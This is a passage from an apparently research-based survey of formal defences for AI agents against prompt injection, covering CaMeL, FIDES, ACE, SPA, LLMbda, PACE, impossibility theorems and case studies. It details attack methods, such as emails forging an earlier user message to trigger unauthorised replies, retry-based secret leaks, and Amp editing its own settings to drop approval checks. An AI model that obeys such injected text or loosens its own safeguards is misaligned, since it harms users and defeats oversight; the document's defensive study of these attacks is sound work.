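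The FIDES evaluation labeled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used that field, which helped the result. The result therefore shows what FIDES can do when somebody has already identified every route of attack, but a company that labels its own data has no list of those routes.

### A trusted program with tracked data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. One language model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads anything from outside. An interpreter runs this program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an email, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it, and the interpreter stores the result with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy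 function checks these records and allows or denies the call. An injected instruction can change an extracted value, but it cannot add a step to the program.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is sound, and that its designers called formalisation a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues also found leaks in the tracking. One involves a program with two public variables, A and B, which both start as true:

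1. If Alice's bank balance is above a threshold, set A to false.
2. If A is still true, set B to false.
3. If B is still true, send an email to the attacker.

If the balance is high, the interpreter sets A to false and labels it secret. It then skips the assignment in step 2, so B remains true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, B becomes false and no email goes out. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is high, even though B is never labeled secret. CaMeL misses this leak because it labels a variable only when it runs an assignment, and here the skipped assignment reveals the secret. Researchers have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

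An attacker would have trouble exploiting it, because the model that writes CaMeL's programs never reads the attacker's text. But the example shows that noninterference does not hold for every program CaMeL can run.

Another leak comes from code outside the interpreter. If a policy stops a program, an ordinary Python loop starts a new attempt without the previous attempt's labels. Whether an attempt was blocked can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a text string makes the value trusted.

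*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python makes it harder to establish in advance where data may flow, because errors can change which code runs next and a program can inspect and alter itself while running. The paper recommends a smaller language designed for security.

### Plans checked before they run

ACE, a design from Northeastern University, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. *ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, assumes a stronger attacker than earlier designs did, one who controls one or more of the apps that the agent can use, including their descriptions. A planner normally reads those descriptions to choose an app, so a malicious description could cause it to choose the attacker's.

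To prevent this, ACE first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, such as "read this file, then email its contents to John". It then matches each abstract step to an installed app. A program checks the resulting concrete plan and rejects it if any step would cause a flow of information that isn't permitted. Finally, ACE runs the accepted plan with the apps isolated from each other.

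The check establishes a property of each accepted plan, provided that the labels are right and the software executes the plan exactly as written. In tests, ACE stopped every attack from two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and completed more than 80% of the tasks in a tool-use test set. These headline results are not directly comparable with the AgentDojo figures for FIDES.

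*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to agents that store data between requests. In its example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The attack needs no injected instruction, because a correct plan with the wrong account number still pays the attacker. SPA therefore saves the labels with the data. On Tuesday, the planner receives only a description of the saved invoice, and the payment must pass the same check as if the invoice had just arrived.

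SPA's plans consist of six simple kinds of step. A checker examines each plan before it runs and accounts for values that may depend on which branch the plan follows. If a plan fails the check, SPA rejects the request without giving the planner a reason, and there are no retries that could leak a secret. No attacks succeeded in AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded in a version with several requests in a row.

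### A theorem about running code

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed. LLMbda programs can query a language model, open a separate conversation or clear one, and run code that the model writes. Each value and each conversation has a label. The interpreter also keeps a label that records which data led the program to its current point. If a secret determines whether the program writes to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program, which avoids the leak from skipped assignments.

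The theorem allows a secret to influence whether the program finishes, but nothing else that a public observer sees. To state this precisely, take two inputs that differ only in their secrets. Let μ₀(*o*) and μ₁(*o*) be the probabilities that the program finishes and the observer sees *o*. The theorem requires a single function ω such that

ω(*o*) ≥ μ₀(*o*) and ω(*o*) ≥ μ₁(*o*) for every *o*, and the values of ω add up to at most 1.

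A program that prints "no" if a secret bit is 0 and "yes" if it is 1 violates the condition, because ω("no") and ω("yes") would both have to be 1, which adds up to 2. If a program prints "done" for 0 and never finishes for 1, setting ω("done") to 1 satisfies the condition. If a program always finishes, the two distributions must be identical.

In general, the distance between the distributions is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. A run that the policy stops counts as not finishing, so the guarantee is weaker for an agent that the policy often stops. Software outside LLMbda that automatically restarts such an agent could enlarge this small leak.

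The proof uses a second way to run the program, in which the interpreter replaces a computation with an empty value as soon as its label becomes secret. This version never uses the secret, so its results have the same distribution for both inputs. It also finishes at least as often as the original, because it skips work that might get stuck. Its distribution can therefore serve as ω.

The theorem holds whatever the language model writes, because even programs written by a model controlled by the attacker go through the same checks. LLMbda also has a command, *endorse*, that marks untrusted data as trusted. The command deliberately removes the protection against untrusted data influencing actions, but a second theorem shows that no use of it can leak secrets.

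Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle. Their interpreter is itself a Lean program, and another theorem shows that its results follow the mathematical rules of the language. To their knowledge, it is the first program for running agents to have machine-checked security theorems proved about it. None of the other designs links proof and code in this way, but the parts that must still be trusted include Lean itself and the code that contacts the language model over the network. The correctness theorem also assumes that the model draws each response independently from a fixed distribution for the given conversation. The theorems treat tools and data sources as parts of the program, so a developer who connects a real bank has to label its data correctly and add checks that run before its payments.

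Garby and colleagues tested the language by writing an agent in it for AgentDojo's bank. The agent first debugs its program on artificial data, because error messages from a real run could contain untrusted text. Once the program works, the agent runs it once on the benchmark's bank. The program may contain *endorse* commands, but the model writes them before the agent reads any outside data.

Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The program had endorsed the file, so the theorems did not cover this attack. Without *endorse*, the interpreter blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked the honest payment.

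Most of the failed attacks provide little evidence about the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never include, so any agent that fixed its plan in advance would probably have resisted. Two of the three models resisted every attack in the other 47 combinations, which are more informative, but with so few combinations, the 95% confidence interval for their resistance rate still runs from 92.4% to 100%.

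### Completed tasks with and without checks

The following figures give the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Design | Environments | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with labels | All four | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | All four | 61% | 50% |
| SPA | All four | 53% | 29% |
| CaMeL, as rerun by Garby and colleagues | Bank | 67% | 38% |
| LLMbda agent | Bank | Always on | 75% |

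The figures for the basic agent and FIDES are GPT-4o averages over the environments, and those for CaMeL and the LLMbda agent come from GPT-5.2. Differences between rows partly reflect the models and tasks, so comparisons within a row are more reliable.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, meaning 8 percentage points when both agents have checks. Its completion rate is 34 points lower than that of a basic agent without checks. A stronger model reduces this loss because it makes fewer mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points.

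The LLMbda agent appears to avoid the drop in task success, but Garby and colleagues tested it on only 16 tasks, three times each, and the 95% confidence interval extends 19 points in either direction. The agent also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data that CaMeL would refuse. Removing *endorse* from the Qwen3.7-plus version reduced successful runs from 36 to 30 out of 48.

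Some of the loss is unavoidable. A user who tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file wants outside text to determine what the agent does, which the first of the two rules forbids. Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's loss to plans that pass outside data to sensitive actions. In its designers' tests, TypeGuard, another system with such checks, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without them and 8 with them. Garby and colleagues report that the designers concluded that many of the tasks involve flows that no secure policy would allow. A low score can therefore mean that the design is clumsy or that the benchmark includes unsafe tasks.

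### A proof that assumes a correct translation

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that requires an agent to state each action in a fixed format. Software translates the action into a logical formula, and a program called an SMT solver checks whether the formula is consistent with a list of safety rules. In one example, the agent may transfer at most 500 a day, and only an agent with a high privilege level may change this limit. If the agent has already transferred 450 and requests another 100, the monitor refuses because the total would be 550. Since the monitor checks the daily total, an attacker can't get around the limit by splitting a large payment into small ones.

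According to the theorem, the system satisfies the rules after every step. The proof is by induction. The system satisfies the rules at the start. At each later step, nothing changes if the solver finds a contradiction, and the action goes ahead if it finds none. To conclude that the rules still hold after the action, Wu and colleagues assume "structured intent fidelity", which means that the formula captures what the action does and that the action has no other effects.

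Most of the difficulty lies in this assumption. If a bank's agent can also set up standing orders, and the translation doesn't count them towards the total, more than 500 could leave the account in a day even though the solver checked every formula correctly. An incomplete translation is also dangerous because the solver only looks for some set of values that satisfies all the formulas. If the translation left out the amount of a transfer, the solver could fill in zero and approve a transfer of any size.

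Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by copying the values directly from the request and keeping the set of actions small enough for people to audit. They acknowledge that their method shows only that an agent breaks none of the listed rules, so an attacker can exploit any danger the rules omit. "Provably secure" thus means secure with respect to those rules, if the translation is right. In the financial test, no attack succeeded and the monitor blocked no legitimate request. The test was one of two scenarios built to illustrate the mechanism, and Wu and colleagues do not present the results as a statistical measure of security.

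### A proof about one version and tests of another

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about what they have not proved, calling noninterference "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim". PACE checks each tool call just before it runs. One check looks for recorded paths by which secrets or untrusted data could reach a harmful effect, and proposes where to cut them. Another determines whether the user's request authorised the call's effects.

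The check comes so late because a review before installation may miss the danger. Suppose two mail plug-ins have the same code, which sends whatever text the model supplies. One comes with instructions to use a fixed template, and the other with instructions to include a password. A reviewer who examines only the code cannot tell them apart. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that if a reviewer has the same evidence for a safe plug-in and a leaking one, no sound review based on that evidence can exempt either from checks at run time.

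The main theorem about PACE covers chains of events that lead from a secret or from untrusted data to a harmful effect. If PACE's records represent every link in such a chain and the software makes the proposed cut, the chain cannot be completed at that call. The records do not reliably capture a secret that the model paraphrases, translates or splits into pieces. An attacker may also learn something from seeing that PACE refused a call.

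The theorem applies to a version of PACE that always keeps the cuts. The experiments used a different version, in which a call that the path check blocked can be restored if the authorisation check approves it. Li, Wang and colleagues state that a restored call may lose the guarantee about paths.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested an agent using a Qwen model on a selection of AgentDojo tasks. It completed 76.8% of them without defences, 13.6% with the path check alone, and 67.2% with the full experimental version. Much of the experimental version's usefulness thus seems to come from restoring calls that the theorem requires it to block. The 67.2% result therefore doesn't apply to the version with the proof, which they did not test and which would probably complete far fewer tasks.

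We should also be cautious about the paper's comparison with other designs. In AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 0.3% of cases with a Qwen model, 28% with a DeepSeek model and 36% with an OpenAI model. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policies on, the attacks failed in every completed run. However, the two teams used different models, and Garby and colleagues tested only the banking tasks. Both teams were presenting competing designs, and one of them may have set up CaMeL badly. A theorem about CaMeL would help us judge which result is due to its design.

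### Adaptive attacks on defences outside the model

In these AgentDojo tests, no attacker revised the attacks to defeat the design under test. Ma and colleagues ran adaptive attacks in 2026 and found them less successful against defences that restrict an agent's actions than against filters. Li, Wang and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of PACE. They selected 30 attacks that required an action the user had not authorised, and let an automated attacker search for better wording over up to 50 episodes per attack. It succeeded in 21 of the 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate against PACE extends to 11.4%.

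The agent protected by PACE still requested the attacker's action 157 times, and the monitor blocked every request. The attacker evidently fooled the model many times, so the protection came from the monitor. The monitor doesn't evaluate wording, so an attacker gains little by improving it.

The test left out attacks that stay within what the user has authorised, which are harder to stop. The two successful attacks on the LLMbda agent were of this kind, since the user had asked it to pay whatever the file said. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and placed it outside their threat model. An attacker who knows that an agent has such a monitor does not need to plant a hidden instruction to misuse a tool, because a believable invoice with the wrong account number may be enough if the user has told the agent to pay it.

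## Theoretical limits of filters, policies and proofs

Without its *endorse* command, the LLMbda interpreter blocked the payment to an attacker, but it would also have blocked a legitimate one. Several researchers have argued that defences inevitably block some legitimate actions, or even that no defence can stop every attack. Their proofs are short enough to follow step by step, and some cover much less than their main claims suggest.

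### A Gödel argument against guardrails

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The article appeared in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026. NIST, where Vassilev works, said in its announcement of the article that some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules. In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) counts approval workflows, rules about tool use, and filters for prompts and answers as guardrails. If the argument worked for all of these, it would also apply to the monitor that protects Alice's account number.

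The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A policy blocks some set of prompts. This set is infinite, because an attacker can always make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text. A checker accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
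2. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. This program contains the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and a fixed amount of other code. For large *n*, it is much shorter than *n* bits.
4. If the program ever output an *x*, then a short program would have output *x*, and the statement that the checker accepted would be false. A reliable checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement for any *x*, although the statement is often true.

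This shows that some true statements about the length of programs have no proof that the checker would accept. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow, because every *x* in the proof comes from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. The checker cannot establish that *x* has no short program, but a filter can block *x* without establishing this.

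Suppose a filter accepts only the prompts "Summarise my newest email" and "What is on my calendar today?" It blocks infinitely many prompts, and a program can list them, so Vassilev's theorem applies. Yet no adversarial prompt gets past this filter. The filter is almost useless, but because the headline was about every finite set of guardrails, this one exception shows that the theorem does not imply it.

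Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker won't accept a false statement, but the theorem was supposed to produce a true one. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a table with the right decision for each would also be a perfect filter. Nobody could compile such a table, and Vassilev rightly says that no organisation could test all the prompts that fit into a modern model. But that argument is about resources and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

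A prompt can include a program for the agent to run. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually print a given secret. A filter that must judge programs before they run will therefore let some harmful ones through or block some harmless ones. This limit applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, and a developer can still make the filter secure by having it block every program it cannot prove harmless.

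### Prompts that a fast filter cannot decode

Unlike Vassilev's theorem, a result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) concerns prompts that get past a filter. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a predictable amount of computing time to solve, even with clever methods. In outline, an attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and answers the hidden request. If the filter must run much faster than the model, it can do little better than guess which prompts contain a puzzle.

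The proof assumes that nobody can find a shortcut for solving the puzzles, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. More importantly, the theorem is about a model constructed for the purpose. For any language model, the researchers can describe a slightly slower one that responds to the disguised prompts almost exactly as the original would to the harmful requests. They don't show that today's models decode such prompts. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, or a monitor that checks tool calls. By the time the model requests a tool, it has solved the puzzle, and the monitor receives the request in plain form.

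### The defense trilemma

In April 2026, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, published a geometric argument about wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. They assume that every prompt *x* has a score *f*(*x*) for how far the model's response departs from acceptable behaviour. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They prove that no wrapper *D* can have all of these properties:

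- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ.
- Completeness: every rewritten prompt is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for all *x*.

The score must also be continuous, and the space of prompts must be connected (roughly, all in one piece) and contain both safe and unsafe prompts.

To see why, suppose that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that each number is its own score, and that the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. A continuous wrapper can't suddenly move 0.5 somewhere else, so it leaves 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete. In the general proof, the unchanged prompts likewise include all the safe ones and, by continuity, every prompt that safe ones come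 arbitrarily close to. In a connected space, some of those lie exactly on the threshold.

The theorem therefore guarantees a failure only at the threshold. In the example, a wrapper that turns every number above 0.5 into 0.5 is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and never outputs a number above the threshold. If a score of exactly 0.5 is harmless, this wrapper does everything a developer could want. Bhatt and colleagues accept this point and advise developers to set the threshold so that borderline behaviour is harmless.

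They also prove that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold if *G* > ℓ(*K* + 1). Here *G* is how steeply the score rises at the threshold, *K* limits how much the wrapper can stretch distances between prompts, and ℓ limits how quickly the score changes along the path on which the wrapper moves a prompt. The condition holds if the wrapper moves prompts in directions that barely change the score. The wrapper in the example moves prompts straight towards safety, so *G*, *K* and ℓ all equal 1 and the condition fails.

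Bhatt and colleagues tested this theorem on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses with 82 measured points, 66 of them unsafe. In the trivial case of a wrapper that changes nothing, the theorem correctly predicted that all 66 would stay unsafe. They then built a smooth wrapper that moved prompts at 89.5 degrees to the direction that lowers the score fastest. The theorem predicted that three points would stay unsafe, and they did. Wrappers that could move each prompt by up to eight cells on the map left no unsafe points, but they were not continuous, so the theorem does not apply to them. The tests agree with the theorem, but they don't show that developers build the kind of wrapper it covers.

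Real text fits the premises poorly. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between two sequences that differ in one token. Prompts therefore form a space of separate points, which is not connected under the usual definition. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can draw a continuous surface through any finite set of measured scores, and that the theorem then holds for every such surface. But the point where the wrapper fails may lie between real prompts, where it matches no text an attacker could type. The premises are more plausible for a wrapper that alters the numerical vectors into which a model converts text, though an attacker can still reach only the vectors that some text produces.

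Bhatt and colleagues also prove a theorem for finite sets of prompts that needs no geometry. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, it must give two different prompts the same rewrite. For example, a wrapper that turns an attack into "Summarise this email" gives the same output when the original prompt is the safe "Summarise this email". A complete wrapper is therefore possible, but it loses the information about which prompts were attacks. A developer who needs that information has to record it before the rewriting.

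Many real filters are also discontinuous on purpose. They return yes or no, and a tiny change in the prompt can change the result. In the example with numbers, a filter that replaces everything from 0.5 upwards with 0 preserves all safe prompts and is complete. Bhatt and colleagues list such filters among the defences that their theorem doesn't cover, along with filters on the model's output, human review, changes to the model's training, and systems that may reject a prompt. They checked about 360 theorems in Lean, so the mathematics is probably right, but these checks can't establish whether English is a connected space.

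### Requests that would be legitimate if they were true

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) starts from attacks that don't look like attacks. For example, an email with no hidden command might ask an agent to refund a trip and state that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is genuine, but not if the sender made it up.

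Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it may flow, such as with consent. An attacker can lie about any of these. An agent will carry out attacks if it believes all such claims, but rejecting them all would block honest requests.

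The appendix contains the formal version. Let *w* be the true state of the world and *a* an action, such as paying the refund. Before acting, the agent observes *O*(*w*), which consists of the evidence it has verified and the claims it hasn't. Suppose there are two states *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ such that

- *a* is appropriate in *w*⁺ and inappropriate in *w*⁻,
- an attacker can bring about the unverified claims in *w*⁻, and
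- *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻).

Since the agent observes the same thing in both states, it performs *a* with the same probability *p* in both. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more.

This proof is hard to dispute, because nearly everything depends on the premise that such a pair of states exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem does not establish that one exists in every deployment. If the agent can ask the head of department over a channel that the attacker doesn't control, the answers differ between the two states, and the theorem no longer applies to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that attackers can invent new contexts without limit, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This seems right for an assistant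 that deals with strangers all day, but it is less convincing for an agent with one narrow task and a complete list of approved payments.

The theorem also doesn't settle which error to prefer. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests that look alike is forged, and that refusing an honest one costs £5 of somebody's time. Carrying them all out is cheaper on average than refusing them all if a successful attack costs less than about £5,000. But attackers decide how many forgeries to send, and a company's policy may affect that decision, so the share of forgeries may differ from last year's.

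### Experiments with an email assistant

To test filters against this kind of deception, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, with a single clause differing within each pair. One email falsely claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. They tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for injected text, could distinguish the two kinds of email. The versions had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless email, so guessing would give 0.5.

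The classifiers had little chance in this test. They saw only the email, but the falsehood was about what the user had authorised, and the researchers had banned typical injection vocabulary from the dataset. The result still matters to anyone who relies on such a classifier, because attackers can avoid that vocabulary too.

Training a model to resist injections did not help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model sent replies to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim and 49.8% of those that did not. Meta SecAlign, which had been trained to resist injections, sent replies to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The false claims raised each model's reply rate only slightly, which suggests that they mattered less than the models' general failure to respect a request for a summary.

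The main attack targeted Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used a second copy of the model to write the emails. The second copy received the target's instructions and feedback on each attempt, and it had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The unimproved emails had led to an unauthorised message in one in 150 scenarios (0.67%), while the improved emails succeeded in 96.7%. The attacker most often forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it further down in the email, and the target treated it as a real instruction from the user. The best emails, sent unchanged to other models, succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

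Attacks that used only arguments, such as that leaving a client waiting would cause harm, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They reached a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so that figure probably overstates how well arguments alone work.

The set-up favoured the attacker in that the target had instructions to send a message without asking the user whenever it judged this appropriate. In every scenario, the user had asked only for something like a summary, so a monitor that withheld the sending tool for such requests would have stopped every attack without hindering the user's task. The experiments thus show how badly a model can judge claims of authority, but not the trade-off in the theorem, which appears only if the user's task sometimes requires the action that the attacker wants.

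### A monitor that refuses outright

Alice's assistant shows what protection remains possible. It reads her email after her account number has entered its memory, and a fence withdraws Fetch before the first untrusted text arrives. The monitor only compares the name of the requested tool with a short list. This requires no proof about the email, so Vassilev's unprovable truths don't affect it, and the monitor isn't a wrapper in the sense of the trilemma because it doesn't rewrite prompts. The theorem of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian does cover it, as the extreme case *p* = 0, in which the monitor never allows the attack but always blocks the honest request that looks the same.

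For a plain summary, this costs Alice nothing. Now suppose she also wants the assistant to follow a tracking link in the email and tell her when her parcel will arrive. The assistant has to use Fetch after reading the email, and the developer must choose a rule:

| Rule for Fetch after the email | Summary | Parcel date | Can an injection send the number to the attacker's site? |
|---|---|---|---|
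| Always allow | Works | Works | Yes |
| Always refuse | Works | Fails | No |
| Allow only one courier's site | Works | Works for that courier | Not directly |
| Alice approves the exact address | Works | Works after approval | Only if she approves it |

Whether "not directly" holds depends on the courier, whose website might pass on or publish what it receives. A developer could also remove the cause of the conflict by keeping the account number out of the assistant's memory for this task, since the assistant doesn't need it to look up a parcel. The assistant could then keep Fetch. An injection could still send out other information the assistant has, but not the account number.

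The rule about Fetch doesn't protect the summary itself. An injected instruction could make the assistant report the attacker's telephone number as the new number for Alice's bank. Alice asked for a summary, so the monitor cannot forbid writing one without ending the task. The monitor cannot distinguish the harmful action from the useful one here, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument applies in full.

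*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another advantage of explicit rules over trained filters. If a developer narrows the set of permitted actions and nothing else changes, every action that was forbidden before is still forbidden. But a filter retrained against new attacks may let through something that the old one caught.

### From a user's words to a formal policy

The monitor can only enforce the rule it has. Suppose Alice says, "Don't send my financial details to strangers." A developer might translate this into a rule that blocks any message containing data labelled "account number" unless the recipient is in her address book. Even if the monitor enforced this rule perfectly, the assistant could still tell anyone her salary. It also couldn't give her account number to a new employer who was not in her address book, even at her request.

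*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the standard for a correct translation. The natural-language text *N* and the formal policy *P* must authorise the same actions in every state the system can reach. The leaked salary breaks this condition because *P* permits something that *N* forbids, and the blocked message to the employer breaks it because *P* forbids something that *N* permits.

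Nobody can check this condition directly. To compare the two, a checker must know what *N* requires in each state, and Alice's sentence leaves that open. Is a colleague she has never met a stranger? Does the price of her holiday count as a financial detail? A person or a language model has to decide, and either may decide differently next time. Any automatic check is therefore itself uncertain. The paper breaks the difficulty down into three research problems:

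- Grounding: someone has to fix what the words refer to. For Alice's sentence, this means a list of the assistant's possible actions and definitions of "financial details" and "stranger" that a program can apply.
- Checkability: even with fixed definitions, comparing *N* with *P* is unreliable. Researchers might improve this by restricting how people phrase their instructions or which rules *P* may contain, but it is unclear whether the check could become reliable enough to give a meaningful guarantee.
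- Synthesis: a program that translates *N* into *P* should come with a limit on how far the two can differ, and should be able to revise *P* as the task develops. Existing systems mostly ask a language model for the translation and do not validate the result.

A limit on the difference between *P* and Alice's intentions would need careful wording, because even if they disagreed in only 0.1% of ordinary situations, an attacker could try to steer the assistant into one of those.

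Programmers have the same problem. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between an informal request and a program's exact behaviour the "intent gap", and argues that AI-written code makes it much larger. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* states that software can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user wanted. Companies are trying to build translators anyway. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe one from Amazon Web Services for regulated industries such as finance and health care.

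Another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggests that users could reduce the problem by stating limits explicitly. An agent received a colleague's email requesting an internal task, which the user had authorised, and a message to an outsider, which the user had not. When the user had only described what was allowed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the outsider in 6 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34, and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added a sentence saying that messages to outsiders needed approval, GPT-5.2 still contacted the outsider in 12 scenarios, and the other two models never did. However, the user had to foresee the problem to add that sentence.

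### Whether anyone can specify harm

Some researchers want guarantees that an AI system will not cause harm at all. This requires a specification of harm, which is less definite than the subject of Alice's sentence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

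The first argument for this approach is that a record of passed tests is not enough when a failure could be catastrophic, for the reasons Anderson's panel gave about tiger teams. Supporters can also point out that a safety specification need not describe everything people value, just as an engineer can require that a bridge carry a certain load without defining a good bridge. The specification can rule out a few outcomes that almost everyone considers unacceptable, and err on the side of caution where the boundary is unclear. A written specification also gives other people something exact to criticise, which they don't have if the limits exist only in a model's training.

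Critics doubt that the approach can cover the most important dangers. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof about effects in the physical world is only as good as the model of that world. Proving that a message will do no harm would require a model of the person who reads it. A program also cannot look up whether an output is "harmful" or "correct". The same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner, and an accurate summary may leave out the one sentence that Alice needed. People disagree about such cases even when they know all the facts, and writing a specification would mean choosing between their views. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem avoids this difficulty by taking the norm as given.

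A supporter might answer that software companies already make such decisions, less openly, whenever they train a model to refuse some requests. That is a good reason to write specifications down, but written specifications can still be incomplete. Much of the disagreement is about how far narrow specifications can go. A program can check that "the account number does not reach any server outside this list", and both sides can accept that condition. "The assistant does nothing harmful" would have to cover the payment of a believable invoice. Whether that payment is harmful depends on whose account number it contains, which perhaps only the attacker knows at the time.

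## Failures in deployed agents and in verified software

Even a narrow claim, such as that Alice's account number reaches only servers on a given list, can fail if the real system violates an assumption behind the claim. Researchers have documented such failures in deployed agents and in software with machine-checked proofs.

### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents, most of them commercial products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Claude Code and Devin. It calls the attacks recent and representative but does not explain how they were chosen. Ten come from Johann Rehberger's blog, which the paper also lists as an affiliation, and the eleventh from the security company Zenity. A list compiled from cases of deleted files or fraudulent payments would have been different.

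The researchers classified each attack by which of five computer security principles it violated, both in a summary table and in written descriptions. The table and the descriptions differ for three of the attacks.

| Principle | Meaning | Attacks, by the table | Attacks, by the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
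| Least privilege | A component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | 2 | 1 |

The eleven-out-of-eleven result for information flow is less informative than it looks, because the researchers sometimes read the principle so broadly that every successful prompt injection would violate it. They define it as a rule against leaking sensitive data, but in one of the Devin cases they count it as violated because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown source.

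Two of the cases relate closely to conditions that a proof about a monitor would need. Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph, could edit the settings file that determined which commands it ran without approval. An injected instruction could therefore make Amp loosen the rules and then run commands that would otherwise have needed approval. The monitor did not meet the Anderson panel's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

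Claude Code failed differently. It asked for the user's approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its list of exempt commands mistakenly included one that could also send data out. The check followed this list correctly, so a proof that it did would have been correct but would not have protected anyone's data.

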